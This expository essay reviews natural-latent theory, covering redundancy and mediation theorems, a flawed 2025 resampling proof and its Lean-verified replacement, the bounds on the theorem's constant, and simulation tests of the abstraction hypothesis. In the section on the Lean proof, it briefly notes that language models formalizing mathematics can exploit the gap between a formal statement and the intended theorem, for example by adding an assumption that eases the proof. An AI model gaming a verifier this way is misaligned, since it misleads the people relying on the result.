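A commenter gave an example that Wentworth and Lorell endorsed. A trading firm predicts share prices by averaging several models, and finds a "market factor" that can be worked out from either half of the shares and that explains why prices move together. If both properties still hold when the firm changes the models' weights, every model must take the market factor into account. If one model just outputs random prices, giving it more weight will reveal that it ignores the factor.

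The post has two versions of the theorem. In the stronger version, the errors must be at most ε for *every* set of weights. Some of these sets put all the weight on one distribution, so the conclusion follows immediately. The weaker version requires only that the errors don't change, to first order, when the weights move slightly from their current values.

The weaker version holds for redundancy even without the stability condition, because the mixture's error is at least the weighted average of the separate errors. It fails for mediation. Suppose two fair coins always match under P1 and always differ under P2. An equal mixture makes them independent, so a constant is an exact natural latent. If the weight on P1 is α, the mediation error is 1 − h(α) bits, where h(α) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability α. This error is smallest at α = 1/2, so a slight change of weights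 there has no first-order effect. The conditions hold with ε = 0, but under P1 the constant leaves a full bit of dependence unexplained. The error in the published proof is the step that replaces an average under one distribution with an average under another.

The stronger version is sound but demanding, because it requires checking the latent over every mixture. The bound ε/αj also becomes useless for distributions with very small weights. Alice's latent X1 has an error of less than a billionth of a bit, but dividing that by 2⁻⁵⁰ gives a bound of a million bits, which is exactly X1's error when the channel is broken. The theorem also applies only to a latent that is already given, so it doesn't establish that a stable latent exists or that a learner would prefer it to an unstable one.

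### Programs instead of probabilities

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (July 2024) avoids the problem by removing the shared probability distribution. Solomonoff induction is an idealized prediction method that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. K(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y given x as input.

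In the post's story, a customer in a foreign bar points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for "one of those". The bartender makes another, and it is what the customer expected. They agreed on a category of drink from one or two examples. This is the earlier puzzle about word learning, applied to idealized minds.

Each drink the two have seen is a string, x1, …, xn, and a natural latent is now a string L that meets two conditions:

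- Mediation: L, together with a separate remainder for each drink, is almost the shortest description of all the drinks at once.
- Redundancy: for each drink, L and that drink's remainder are almost the shortest description of that drink alone.

For example, every string might consist of the same 1,000 random bits followed by 500 random bits of its own. The shared 1,000 bits are then a natural latent. If the customer's string L mediates to within ε bits, and the bartender's string L′ is redundant to within ε′ bits, then

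K(L′ | L) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x)).

The O means "at most some constant times", and K(x) is the complexity of all the data. If both strings meet both conditions, a short program can turn either into the other. The bartender makes a new drink by combining L′ with fresh noise, and the customer recognizes it as the same type.

Whether two strings match depends only on the strings, so Alice's and Bob's different expectations matter much less here. They might need about 50 extra bits to describe an outcome they thought unlikely, but that can't make a million-bit latent disappear. In a discussion of the 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell said this version was a way around the problem of approximate agreement. A reader asked how it could be, since it requires both agents to see exactly the same data.

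That objection is fair. The agents no longer have to make the same predictions, but they must receive the same strings, divide them the same way and use the same Turing machine (the idealized computer that runs the programs). Each agent can use background knowledge only if it expects the other to have it too. A person and an AI with different senses don't receive the same strings, so someone would first have to translate their observations into a common form.

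The method also has practical limits. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) describes two well-known problems with Solomonoff's approach. No computer can carry it out exactly, and its starting probabilities depend on the choice of Turing machine, though the predictions from different choices converge as data accumulate. For a million bits of data, the logarithm in the bound is about 20 bits, even before adding the unknown constant, so the theorem is not useful for a concept as small as "hot or cold". A reviewer of the post wanted rigorous examples of these latents and thought that real categories depend partly on what an agent values. Wentworth and Lorell note that most sets of strings have no natural latent.

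### The search for a largest redund

If two agents can choose very different natural latents, it would help to have a standard one to aim for. An obvious candidate is the maximal redund, which contains everything in every other redund. It always exists in the exact case. In the earlier example with two numbers from 1 to 4, it is the block label.

In May 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered a reward in *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* for extending this to approximate redunds, which can have errors of up to ε. They asked whether, for any two observables, there is always a variable Ω that meets these three conditions.

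- Ω is itself an approximate redund.
- Once Ω is known, no other approximate redund gives much more information about the observables.
- Ω is almost a function of the observables.

The errors had to scale with ε, ideally as a small multiple such as 2ε or 3ε, and the bounds had to hold for large errors as well as small ones. A proof would earn $500, plus another $500 for also settling a separate bounty on stochastic and deterministic latents. In August 2025 they reduced the offer to $500, believing they had solved the other problem themselves.

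Putting all the redunds together works in the exact case, but in the approximate case their errors can add up. One commenter used this to propose a counterexample. Suppose X1 is a fair bit and X2 is a copy that is wrong 1% of the time. X1 is a redund with an error of 0.08 bits, the uncertainty about it that remains once X2 is known. Now let X1 contain 1,000 independent fair bits and X2 contain a copy of each, with each copy independently wrong 1% of the time. Each original bit is still a redund with an error of 0.08 bits, so Ω has to contain nearly all of them. But the full list of originals has an error of about 81 bits, while 3ε is only 0.24 bits.

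The commenter did not prove that no other variable could do the same job with a smaller error, but this is true. The pairs are independent, so a variable's redundancy errors for the separate pairs add up to no more than its total error. If Ω has a total error of at most 0.24 bits in each direction, then for at least one of the 1,000 pairs its two errors add up to less than 0.0005 bits. Because the copy can be right or wrong, errors this small force Ω's distribution to be almost the same in either case, and therefore almost the same whether the original is 0 or 1. Pinsker's inequality, a standard bound on how far apart two distributions can be, then gives at least 0.7 bits of remaining uncertainty about that original bit, while the bounty's second condition allows only 0.24.

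So the answer is no if the errors must stay within 3ε, and a less noisy channel with more pairs rules out any other fixed multiple. The bounty notice, last edited in August 2025, lists no winner. The commenter suggested measuring a redund's error as a fraction of its information instead. By that measure, the list of 1,000 bits and a single bit both have an error of 8%. The commenter also suspected that maximal redunds exist for the kinds of distribution found in nature, but nobody in the discussion proved this.

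### What a human and an AI can still rely on

Part of the original guarantee survives when predictions differ. Suppose Alice's concept A is something she can work out from X1, and Bob's latent B explains all the dependence between X1 and X2 in his model. The inequality for a mediator and a redund then gives

H(A | B) ≤ H(A | X2),

with both sides calculated from *Bob's* probabilities. Alice doesn't need Bob to agree with her about everything. She only needs X2 to reveal her concept according to his predictions as well as hers. In the channel example it doesn't, because Bob thinks X2 says almost nothing about X1.

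How closely must they agree for this to hold? A better measure than KL divergence here is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two people give to the same event. Suppose this distance is 1%, and Alice has a rule that always recovers A from X2 by her own predictions. By Bob's predictions, the rule fails at most 1% of the time. Fano's inequality, which turns an error rate into a limit on entropy, then limits how much uncertainty about A remains for someone who knows B:

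| Number of values A can take | Maximum remaining uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 |
| 2^1,000,000 | about 10,000 |

Small disagreements therefore have little effect on simple concepts but can make very detailed ones lose thousands of bits. For the broken channel, the total variation distance is almost 100%, so the inequality guarantees nothing.

A KL divergence below about 0.0003 bits guarantees a distance of at most 1%. A person and an AI might agree that closely about whether a thermometer will read "hot", but probably not about every pixel of a video. Even when they agree perfectly, some error remains for most continuous quantities. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (July 2026) considers pairs of measurements that follow a joint normal distribution. As their correlation approaches 1, the lowest achievable value for the largest of a latent's three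 errors rises to about 0.2 bits. This minimum falls to zero only if the measurements are identical.

The guarantee is therefore most useful for coarse concepts in familiar situations, where the human and the AI both have good reason to make the same predictions. It is weakest when the AI has learned that something people consider almost impossible is true, because the difference between a concept and its absence may then be only 50 bits.

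## From a failed proof to a machine-checked one

Alice's guarantee about Bob's concepts requires a deterministic natural latent, one that either observable alone almost completely reveals. Stochastic natural latents are easier to find in data. If each pair of three measured variables is independent given the third, then any of the three is a stochastic natural latent over the other two, and a researcher can check this without searching for a hidden variable. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one with comparable errors exists too. If so, researchers could look for stochastic latents and still get Alice's guarantee.

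In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof. They announced their own that August but withdrew it after two readers found a mistake in October. In August 2026 Lorell published a new proof, which he had produced with language models and checked by computer.

### Why the exact case is easy

Suppose Λ is an exact stochastic natural latent, and one person sees X1 while another sees X2. Each observable gives as much information about Λ as the pair does, so the two people always hold the same beliefs about Λ, even if neither knows its value. Those beliefs are a variable that both people can compute exactly, so it has no redundancy error. It is also a mediator. Once the beliefs are known, the remaining randomness in Λ is independent of the observables, so since Λ makes the observables independent of each other, the beliefs do too. For the bathroom with 16 possible temperatures, this construction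 gives the "cold" and "warm" groups.

In the approximate case, the two people's beliefs differ slightly. Rounding can make similar beliefs count as the same, but two people whose beliefs are near a boundary may round in different directions. Coarser rounding makes this rarer but raises the mediation error, as with the bias of Carol's coin. The conjecture is that there is always a deterministic latent whose total error is within a fixed multiple of the stochastic latent's. The multiple has to be the same for every distribution, because any distribution has a deterministic natural latent if the allowed errors can grow with the distribution's entropy.

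The best deterministic function of two thermometers' readings can change abruptly with their accuracy. If each thermometer is right 95% of the time, the best function copies one reading and has a total error of 0.45 bits. This is 1.4 times the total for the gas's state, whose three stochastic errors add up to 0.33 bits. If the thermometers are right less than about 94% of the time, a constant does better than a copy. One reader who worked on the bounty could not find a general recipe that switched between them at the right point.

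### The proof of August 2025

The proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* had two halves. The first replaced Λ with a resampled version Λ′, drawn using only X2:

P(X1, X2, Λ′) = P(X1, X2) · P(Λ′ | X2), where Λ′ has the same distribution given X2 as Λ did.

Given X2, X1 gives no further information about Λ′, so one redundancy condition holds exactly. The other should hold approximately, since X1 and X2 contained nearly the same information about Λ. According to a lemma Wentworth and Lorell had published in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, the remaining redundancy error is at most 9 times the larger of the original two.

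In the second half, Wentworth and Lorell looked for Pareto-optimal latents, those for which no other latent lowers one of the three errors without raising another. They argued that if such a latent is at least as good as Λ′, then, as in the exact case, any two of its values compatible with the same observation imply exactly the same distribution for one of the observables. Merging such values loses nothing and leaves a deterministic latent. They called this "a big and very welcome surprise".

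The lemma's own proof had three steps:

1. Replace Λ with a version that is usually blank and only occasionally shows its value. All the errors shrink by the same factor, so it is enough to prove the lemma for tiny errors.
2. For tiny errors, replace the KL divergence with the square of a straight-line distance between distributions, the Hellinger distance.
3. Get from the resampled distribution to the one that meets the redundancy condition in three moves. If each covers a distance of at most √ε, the whole path is at most 3√ε long, and its square is 9ε.

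### The mistake in the resampling lemma

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had planned to try for the bounty. Since the problem now seemed solved, they worked through the published proof instead, hoping to improve its constant. They found a fatal flaw after about 20 hours, as they recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (January 2026).

The mistake is the switch to straight-line distance. The KL divergence behaves like a squared distance only when the ratio between the two distributions' probabilities is close to 1 for each outcome. Blanking out the latent shrinks the probabilities without changing their ratios. Suppose P gives a rare outcome 100 times the probability that Q does. The true divergence is then about 2.2 times the approximation, however small both probabilities become.

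Gillen and Harwood's first counterexample had a ratio above 10, but the lemma allowed at most 9. One of them was at first convinced it was a numerical error and spent a day looking for the bug. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own tests and had also dismissed them as numerical error. The counterexamples held up in exact arithmetic, and the four researchers soon had versions in which the ratio grows without limit.

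A simple case of this kind has two lamps, X1 and X2, and an alarm, Λ. Half the time, both lamps are on. The rest of the time, X1 is off, and X2 is off too except one time in a million. The alarm sounds one time in a thousand when X1 is on, and never when X1 is off.

- Once X1 is known, X2 says nothing more about the alarm, so one redundancy error is zero.
- Once X2 is known, X1 adds about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits about the alarm, which is the other redundancy error.
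- The resampled alarm depends only on X2 and sounds about once in every thousand times that X2 is on. Once X1 is known, X2 now adds about 10⁻⁸ bits about it, some 14 times the original error.

The original alarm never sounds while X1 is off, but the resampled one can. When it does, it reveals that X2 is on, a million-to-one event worth about 20 bits. If X2 came on alone only once in a billion times, the ratio would be 21, and making the event rarer still raises it without limit. (The lemma assumes that every combination of lamps is possible, but giving the missing one a small enough probability hardly changes these figures.)

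The alarm is not a natural latent, because the lamps are far from independent given the alarm, so this example does not rule out the lemma for latents that also mediate well. Earlier numerical tests had suggested that the resampled error never exceeds the sum of all three original errors, but Gillen and Harwood found a case in which it is about 3.4 times that sum. After several days, Wentworth and Lorell wrote that they were more than 80% sure the flaw was fatal for "a pretty big chunk of our theory".

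### Attempts to repair it

One option was to measure error differently. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, Lorell (2025) proved a version of the lemma for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the average of the KL divergences from each of two distributions to their midpoint. No outcome can be more than twice as likely under either distribution as at the midpoint, so a rare outcome can't dominate the total. But the other natural latent theorems use entropy and KL divergence, so this result did not prove the original conjecture.

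Wentworth and Lorell also proved a weaker fact about KL divergence, with some help from a language model. Suppose we change a distribution to meet one redundancy condition, then change the result to meet the other. The total divergence from the original distribution is at most the sum of the divergences that each change would produce alone. The failed lemma had instead measured the second change from the resampled distribution. In the lamp example, averaging over the resampled distribution includes times when the alarm sounds with X1 off, which never happens under the original distribution. Wentworth and Lorell hoped to prove a similar rule for every pattern of dependence, but Lorell soon found numerical counterexamples to the most general version.

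Gillen and Harwood tried to prove the conjecture directly. They started from deterministic latents that are available for any pair of observables. A constant has only a mediation error, I(X1; X2). A copy of X1 has only a redundancy error, H(X1 | X2), and a copy of X2 has the error H(X2 | X1). Harwood, in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, also proved that any function of the two observables has redundancy errors of at most H(X2 | X1) and H(X1 | X2). So there is always a deterministic latent whose error is the smallest of

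I(X1; X2), H(X1 | X2) and H(X2 | X1).

The conjecture would follow if every stochastic latent had an error of at least some fixed fraction of that minimum, but a commenter gave a counterexample. Let X1 and X2 be strings of 2k random bits whose first halves are identical and whose second halves are unrelated. The shared half is a natural latent with zero error, but all three quantities in the list equal k bits. A general proof would therefore have to construct latents that keep part of an observable and discard the rest.

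Gillen and Harwood came close to a proof for the smallest case, in which both observables are fair bits. In that case, the best stochastic latent depends on a root of a sixth-degree polynomial, and the deterministic total is at most about 1.82 times the stochastic one. Tens of hours of automated searching, including over observables with three values each, turned up no higher ratio. They thought the conjecture was probably true and wrote that an automated theorem prover might settle it "in the next year or two".

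### The Lean proof

Getting from the failed proof to a machine-checked one took seven months. Lorell spent about a month experimenting with ways to use language models, and had them write the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean file contains definitions, a statement and a proof. A small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed logical rules and rejects the proof if any step fails. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) illustrates the benefit with Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a short statement but a proof hundreds of pages long. A reader who trusts the kernel only has to check that the Lean statement means the same thing as the informal theorem.

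The result is an inequality between sums of errors. For any two observables with finitely many values, there is a function Γ of the observables such that, for every latent Λ,

I(X1; X2 | Γ) + H(Γ | X1) + H(Γ | X2) ≤ 1771 · [ I(X1; X2 | Λ) + I(Λ; X2 | X1) + I(Λ; X1 | X2) ].

The left side is the total deterministic error of Γ, and the right side is 1,771 times the total stochastic error of Λ. This is slightly stronger than the original conjecture, because one Γ works for every Λ.

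Without Lean, it would have been hard to know whether to believe such a proof. Another reader had spent about two weeks asking Claude Fable, a language model from Anthropic, to prove the conjecture. The model produced a purported proof of a similar result with a large constant. The reader gave up after another week of formalizing it, during which dozens of flaws were found and patched.

The kernel can't check whether the statement is the intended one. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, calls this the "faithfulness gap". Language models can exploit this gap without anyone intending them to, for instance by adding an assumption that makes the proof easier. Here there is good evidence that the statement is the intended one. Another researcher had written the conjecture in Lean before Lorell's announcement, without using AI, and needed only a little extra code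 to derive that version from Lorell's proof. The researcher then ran the result through a stricter checker designed to resist cheating.

An extension to more than two observables shows that the gap matters in practice. A contributor working mainly with GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, announced a Lean proof for any number of observables, with a constant that depends on that number. The proof was valid, but the theorem was weaker than the contributor intended. The contributor had meant latents recoverable from any single observable, but the formal statements covered only latents that remain recoverable when any one observable is missing. The contributor had read those statements and was happy with them, then noticed the mistake while answering a question and later added proofs for the intended case and all the cases in between.

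### How small can the constant be?

The theorem is informative about a real example only if its constant is small enough. For two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin with unknown bias, the bias has a total stochastic error of about 1 bit. A constant variable has a total deterministic error of 3.9 bits, the amount of information the batches share, so the theorem adds something new only if its constant is below 3.9. For the litre of gas, the temperature's total error is also about 1 bit, but the two ends share roughly 30 bits, so a constant below about 30 is enough. A constant of 1771 is too large for the theorem to add anything new in either case.

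Lorell expected a smaller constant to follow, and other people soon reported 698, then 517, then 96 in replies to his announcement. A Lean-checked proof that combines the work of several contributors gives the lowest bound, below 7, which is small enough for the gas example but not for the coin example.

Lorell's numerical tests had suggested that the best possible constant was about 1.84. Others then found distributions that need at least 1.948, then 1.96, and finally more than 2. The proof for the last of these, a distribution on a circle of 30 points, uses exact fractions and interval arithmetic (calculation that tracks the largest possible rounding error) but not Lean. The best possible constant for all finite observables is therefore between 2 and 7. If each observable has only two values, a constant of 2 is enough, and a Lean proof of this is public. Gillen and Harwood's searches missed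 the worst cases because they looked only at observables with very few values.

### Why the errors have to be added

The contributor who extended the theorem disliked the sum. A stronger version would require Γ to have no more mediation error than Λ and bound only Γ's redundancy errors, so that good redundancy could not offset poor mediation. Another reader posted a counterexample written by Claude Opus 5, a later Anthropic model, and the contributor agreed that the stronger version was false.

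In the counterexample, X1 is a fair bit and X2 is a copy that is wrong with probability q. The latent V reveals X1 with probability λ and is otherwise blank, depending on a separate coin toss. Its errors are:

- I(X1; X2 | V) = (1 − λ) · I(X1; X2), because the observables are independent when V reveals X1 and as dependent as before when V is blank.
- I(V; X1 | X2) = λ · h(q), where h(q) is the uncertainty about X1 that remains once X2 is known.
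- I(V; X2 | X1) = 0, because V depends only on X1 and the separate coin.

The goal is a function Γ with no more mediation error than V. A constant Γ fails whenever λ is above zero, because its mediation error, I(X1; X2), is slightly larger than V's. The four combinations of X1 and X2 form a square, with one row for each value of X1 and one column for each value of X2. A non-constant Γ must vary within at least two of the square's four rows and columns. Each row or column in which it varies adds h(q)/2 to its redundancy errors, so their sum is at least h(q). The sum for V is λ · h(q), so the ratio is at least 1/λ, which grows without limit as λ approaches zero.

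With q = 1% and λ = 0.001, V's redundancy errors add up to 0.00008 bits, and Γ's to at least 0.08 bits, a thousand times as much. But a constant has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is only 0.1% larger than V's, so it would qualify as Γ if the theorem allowed that much extra mediation error. The sum in Lorell's theorem allows a slightly larger mediation error in exchange for a smaller redundancy error, so the counterexample doesn't affect it.

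The exchange is necessary because a stochastic latent can be a random mixture of two deterministic latents, here a copy of X1 and a constant, and so achieve any weighted average of their errors, while a deterministic latent has to be one or the other.

### Truth without an explanation

Lorell did not publish his proof in prose, which he joked was unfit "for even impolite human company", and said he had not gone over its internals carefully. The proof still establishes the inequality, to the extent that one trusts the kernel and the formal statement. The 2025 proof was wrong, even though it had a clear explanation that experienced readers found convincing.

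But Wentworth and Lorell had also wanted to learn something from the proof. A proof that constructs Γ step by step would give researchers a method for turning a stochastic latent found in data into a deterministic one. Lorell's first proof isn't constructive, and he listed a simpler, constructive one among his next goals. For small examples a computer could try every function of the observables, but the number of functions grows too quickly for this to work on realistic data. One participant expected a proof with a nearly optimal constant to reveal more about the problem, since a proof that gives 500 when the true constant is about 2 probably relies on steps that have little to do with why the result holds. The proof of the bound below 7 is more promising in this respect, because it comes with a blueprint, a readable outline linked to the Lean code.

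Most of the theory never depended on the conjecture. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* proved in 2024 that such latents are minimal, maximal and unique, assuming only that they exist. The mistake in the resampling lemma also doesn't affect either 2025 version of Wentworth and Lorell's translatability theorem, because neither version converts one kind of latent into the other.

The failed proof influenced which version of the paper Wentworth and Lorell wrote. They had known that deterministic latents gave a cleaner result but worried that such latents were too rare to describe real systems. The August 2025 proof seemed to remove that worry, and they rewrote the paper. The theorems were sound, but this reason for preferring deterministic latents was unproven for the ten months between Gillen and Harwood's discovery and the Lean proof. Even one of the people who improved the constant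 doubted that the conjecture was especially important to research on natural abstractions, compared with much of the remaining work.

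## Tests designed for the hypothesis

We need measurements, not just theorems, to find out whether gases, trees or neural networks contain natural latents. When Wentworth announced the project in April 2021, he proposed one type of experiment for each of the hypothesis's three claims and gave himself six months to work mainly on the project.

| Claim | Planned experiment | Attempts so far |
|---|---|---|
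| Abstractability | Simulate a realistic system in detail, compute which information about one part reaches distant parts, and count its dimensions | A random linear network (2021) and two clusters of particles (2023) |
| Human-compatibility | In the same simulation, check whether that information matches things people have names for | A reader's simulation of particles joined by springs, with no clear result |
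| Convergence | Train a predictor in a simulated environment whose abstractions are already known, and look for them inside it | Informal checks on image networks, whose abstractions nobody knew in advance |

For a simulated gearbox, the claims would be that only a few numbers about each gear matter to the rest of the machine, that one of these numbers is the gear's angle of rotation, and that a network trained to predict the gearbox has a variable for that angle.

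All three experiments require computing information at a distance, which is NP-hard in general. The third also needs an efficient way to tell whether a network has learned a given abstraction. Wentworth hoped that early results would suggest theorems, which would help him choose the next experiments. Finally, he would apply the finished "abstraction thermometer" to the real world and see whether people recognized its output.

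One reader who reviewed the announcement complained that it did not explain what would count as success or failure. The complaint is fair, because if each simulated gear needed 40 numbers, the plan would give no way to decide whether that was few.

Other readers suggested tests of convergence. One proposed training two autoencoders (networks that compress data into a short code and then reconstruct it) on the same data and checking whether a single matrix could convert one network's codes into the other's. Another proposed comparing an AI's internal activity for a concept such as "cat" with brain scans of people thinking of cats. Neither reported running their test, though other researchers have made many such comparisons for their own reasons.

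### A network of 50,000 variables

Wentworth had run one experiment before he announced the plan, and he published it soon afterwards in *Background*. It used a simplified model of a solid object whose pieces push on their neighbours and jiggle with heat. He scattered 50,000 points on a plane and linked nearby ones into a mesh of triangles. Each point was a variable equal to a weighted sum of some of its neighbours plus its own random noise. He then picked three neighbourhoods that were far apart, each with roughly 110 variables, and asked how much of one neighbourhood mattered to another.

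To answer this, he calculated the covariance between every variable in one neighbourhood and every variable in the other. Covariance is the average product of two variables' deviations from their means. It is positive if the variables tend to rise together, and in a network like this one it is zero only if they are independent.

A smaller case shows how to read the result. Suppose three variables in one place equal 1, 2 and 3 times a hidden quantity T, and three variables elsewhere equal 1, 2 and 4 times T, all with independent noise of the same size. If T has a variance of 1, the covariances are:

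| | Y1 | Y2 | Y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| X2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| X3 | 3 | 6 | 12 |

Every row is a multiple of the first, because all the dependence comes from T. Singular value decomposition splits any table of numbers into a sum of simple patterns like this one and gives each pattern a size, called its singular value. This table has only one pattern, with a singular value of about 17. So a single number, X1 + 2·X2 + 3·X3, contains all the information the first place provides about the second.

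These were the five largest singular values in one run of Wentworth's network:

| Neighbourhoods 1 and 2 | Neighbourhoods 1 and 3 |
|---|---|
| 599,000 | 750,000,000,000 |
| 122 | 58,800,000,000 |
| 0.19 | 251,000,000 |
| 0.0010 | 2,240 |
| 0.0002 | 14.6 |

Dropping every pattern after the third for neighbourhoods 1 and 2 changes no covariance by more than about 0.001. This is why a steep fall in singular values suggests that a small summary is enough. Wentworth suspected that any singular value below about a hundred-millionth of the largest was rounding error, which leaves three summary variables in each comparison. A generous count gives at most seven or eight.

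He also checked whether the summary depended on the observer. Two of the variables that summarized neighbourhood 1 were almost the same in both comparisons, with correlations of about 0.996. The hypothesis depends on this result as much as on small summaries, because two distant observers would otherwise have different concepts of the same thing.

Wentworth enlarged the neighbourhood to test whether the summary was just a list of the variables on the neighbourhood's edge, which separate its interior from everything outside. The number of edge variables grew, but the size of the summary did not.

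The pattern of links mattered more. When he linked points at random regardless of distance, so that any two were only a few steps apart, the summaries grew to 10 or 12 variables and often failed to match between observers. He regarded such networks as a poor model of physical space. He set the weights at the boundary between two extremes, where he thought a small summary was least guaranteed. With much smaller weights, noise erases all the information along the way, and with much larger ones, a single pattern dominates the network.

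### How much the linear result proves

A small singular value doesn't always mean little information. Suppose one place has two independent quantities, with standard deviations of a million and 1, and a distant place has an exact copy of each. The singular values are 10¹² and 1. By Wentworth's criterion, the second could be rounding error, even though the distant copy gives that quantity exactly. In the comparison of neighbourhoods 1 and 3, the largest value is so big that the criterion ignores anything below about 7,500, which could include real information. A related method, canonical correlation analysis, avoids this problem of scale by adjusting for how much the variables vary within each place.

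Some fall in the singular values was also predictable. Information crossing the network passes through many layers of random weights, and each layer shrinks or stretches some patterns more than others. If two patterns start at the same size, and one keeps 90% of its size at each layer while the other keeps 80%, then after 100 layers the second is about 130,000 times smaller than the first. Long chains of random linear steps generally produce gaps like this. Wentworth told a commenter that he had strongly expected the experiment to work and had presented all the ideas behind it in a talk the previous December.

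The experiment could have failed, so it counts as a test, though not a severe one. It is good evidence that simple local interactions can produce small summaries that distant observers share. It can't support the human-compatibility claim because, as one reader noted, people don't have concepts for parts of a random network.

Wentworth used the same singular values as evidence in a talk. In his slides, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* (Topos Institute), he concludes that "we can pick the chunks so that the summaries are low-dimensional". This is weaker than the claim that most physical systems have small summaries, because carefully chosen chunks could have small summaries even if most chunks do not.

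### Why chaos changed the plan

In September 2021, after six months, Wentworth reported that the experimental plan had run into "a brick wall". He had hoped to treat more complicated systems as approximately linear over small regions, experiment on them, and use the results to guide the theory. But many systems he cared about are chaotic, so tiny differences in their starting state grow until they affect everything.

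The approximation fails because chaos is a property of the whole system. A chaotic system's path eventually returns very close to where it started, without ever repeating exactly. Within a small region, the paths look nearly straight, and the long loop that brings them back lies outside it. A local approximation can show how quickly nearby paths separate, but not which information survives in the long run.

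The linear method works best in the least chaotic systems, which was a serious problem because chaos is Wentworth's main explanation of why abstractions exist.

He went back to theory and spent much of the six months on the Telephone Theorem and the generalized Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem. Together they suggested a general form for the probability distribution of a system's details. The form is a reference distribution, in which distant parts are independent, multiplied by the exponential of a sum of local terms, which carry all the long-range dependence. If that form was right, a program would only have to find the local terms.

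Wentworth was too optimistic when he felt "very close" to his first big milestone, a program that takes in a detailed simulation and outputs its natural abstractions. He had only rough arguments for the general form, and 18 months later the reviewers were still asking for a major experiment.

### Springs, gravity and images

A reader's project came closest to testing human-compatibility. In a reply on the 2021 announcement, Wentworth had suggested simulating some realistic objects and calculating the Jacobian, a table of how much a small change in each starting position and speed affects each final position and speed. He predicted that the singular vectors with the largest singular values would roughly correspond to whole objects. For example, one vector might cover all the pieces of a single wheel.

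The reader started with five particles, joined by springs into a group of three and a group of two, and later simulated hundreds of particles for more than 1,000 steps. Some of the sensitivities grew enormously, even for wheels that looked stable and had a lot of friction. Wentworth suspected that this was due to chaos at the level of individual particles. The prediction was a good one, since the patterns could easily have failed to match the objects, but the reader reported no clear result.

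Two years later, Wentworth (2023) tried a simpler physical system himself in *A quick-and-dirty test for relatively-low-dimensional interaction in an example system*. He placed two clusters of particles in separate cubes, each one unit wide, with the second shifted by two units in every direction. He wanted to know how many numbers about the first cluster are enough to calculate its gravitational potential at every particle in the second. If k numbers are enough, the Jacobian of those potentials has at most k nonzero singular values.

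His code uses 500 particles in one cube and 450 in the other, so the first cluster has 1,500 position coordinates. The singular values fell in sudden drops separated by long flat stretches. A handful of patterns gave a rough answer, and rounding error obscured all but about the first 120.

Physicists could have predicted most of this. From very far away, a cluster acts like a single mass at its centre, which takes three coordinates to locate. The classical corrections for its shape come in groups of 5, 7, 9 and so on. These groups would explain the staircase, and the first ten, counting the three coordinates as the first group, add up to exactly 120. Wentworth acknowledged that a standard algorithm for calculating gravity already relied on such a summary. The test confirms that gravity between separate clusters abstracts well, but was never likely to count against the hypothesis. Wentworth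 also warned that the method fails for chaotic systems and for systems that change in discrete jumps.

Wentworth's checks on image networks, which he described only in comments, were riskier tests of the hypothesis. An image generator turns a short list of numbers into a picture. Wentworth calculated which changes to that list had the most effect on each patch of the picture. A rough version of the hypothesis predicts that distant patches respond strongly to the same few changes and otherwise respond to different ones. He reported that this was basically correct. But every patch comes from the same list, so some sharing is built in, and he gave no figures showing how much more he had found. He called the work "rough heuristic testing" and said that he had not carefully derived the predictions from the theory.

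He also tried to match features between separately trained networks. On a simple classifier of handwritten digits, a few images that the network got wrong, or only just got right, dominated the results, and the effect he was looking for contributed little. A different method, which applied the hypothesis directly to the images produced by networks trained on the same data, worked much better on a simple generative model. The disappointing classifier result shows that his tests could fail, but without a full write-up nobody can say whether the failure was due to the hypothesis or the method.

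Searches of research preprints and the web, including web searches for simulations, image classifiers and word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words), found no other purpose-built test with published results. The searches did not cover the project lists of research fellowships, so they may have missed small student projects. The field is also small, and an outside survey of AI safety research estimates that between one and ten people work on natural abstractions full time.

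### Searching data for three variables

In August 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* proposed a more practical test that doesn't need a simulation or a trained network. The test is to search datasets for stochastic natural latents by finding three variables, each of which mediates between the other two.

Suppose a dataset has three columns, X, Y and Z, for three batches of 25 readings of the same box of gas, taken with the 90%-accurate thermometers of the earlier examples. The search has two steps:

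1. Check that the columns have something in common. Any two batches share almost 1 bit of information, because both reveal the state of the gas.
2. Check the dependence that remains between each pair once the third column is known: I(X; Y | Z), I(X; Z | Y) and I(Y; Z | X). All three are below a millionth of a bit.

The columns pass. The next step is to compute the deterministic constraint between them. Here the constraint is the majority reading, "hot" or "cold", which is almost always the same in all three batches.

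Single thermometers fail the test. Two readings share 0.32 bits, and 0.09 bits remain once a third reading is known, because one thermometer is too unreliable to stand in for the state of the gas. The three conditional terms add up to 0.27 bits. A recent proof lowered the theorem's constant to below 7, but the theorem still guarantees only a deterministic latent with a total error below about 1.9 bits. A constant variable does better, with an error of 0.32 bits.

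A search also has to exclude some trivial results. The first step is necessary because three unrelated columns would pass the second. Three columns that record the same temperature in Celsius, Fahrenheit and kelvin pass both steps but reveal nothing new. A causal chain usually fails. For example, if rain makes the ground wet and wet ground makes people slip, the state of the ground mediates between rain and falls. But rain doesn't mediate between wet ground and falls when sprinklers can also wet the ground.

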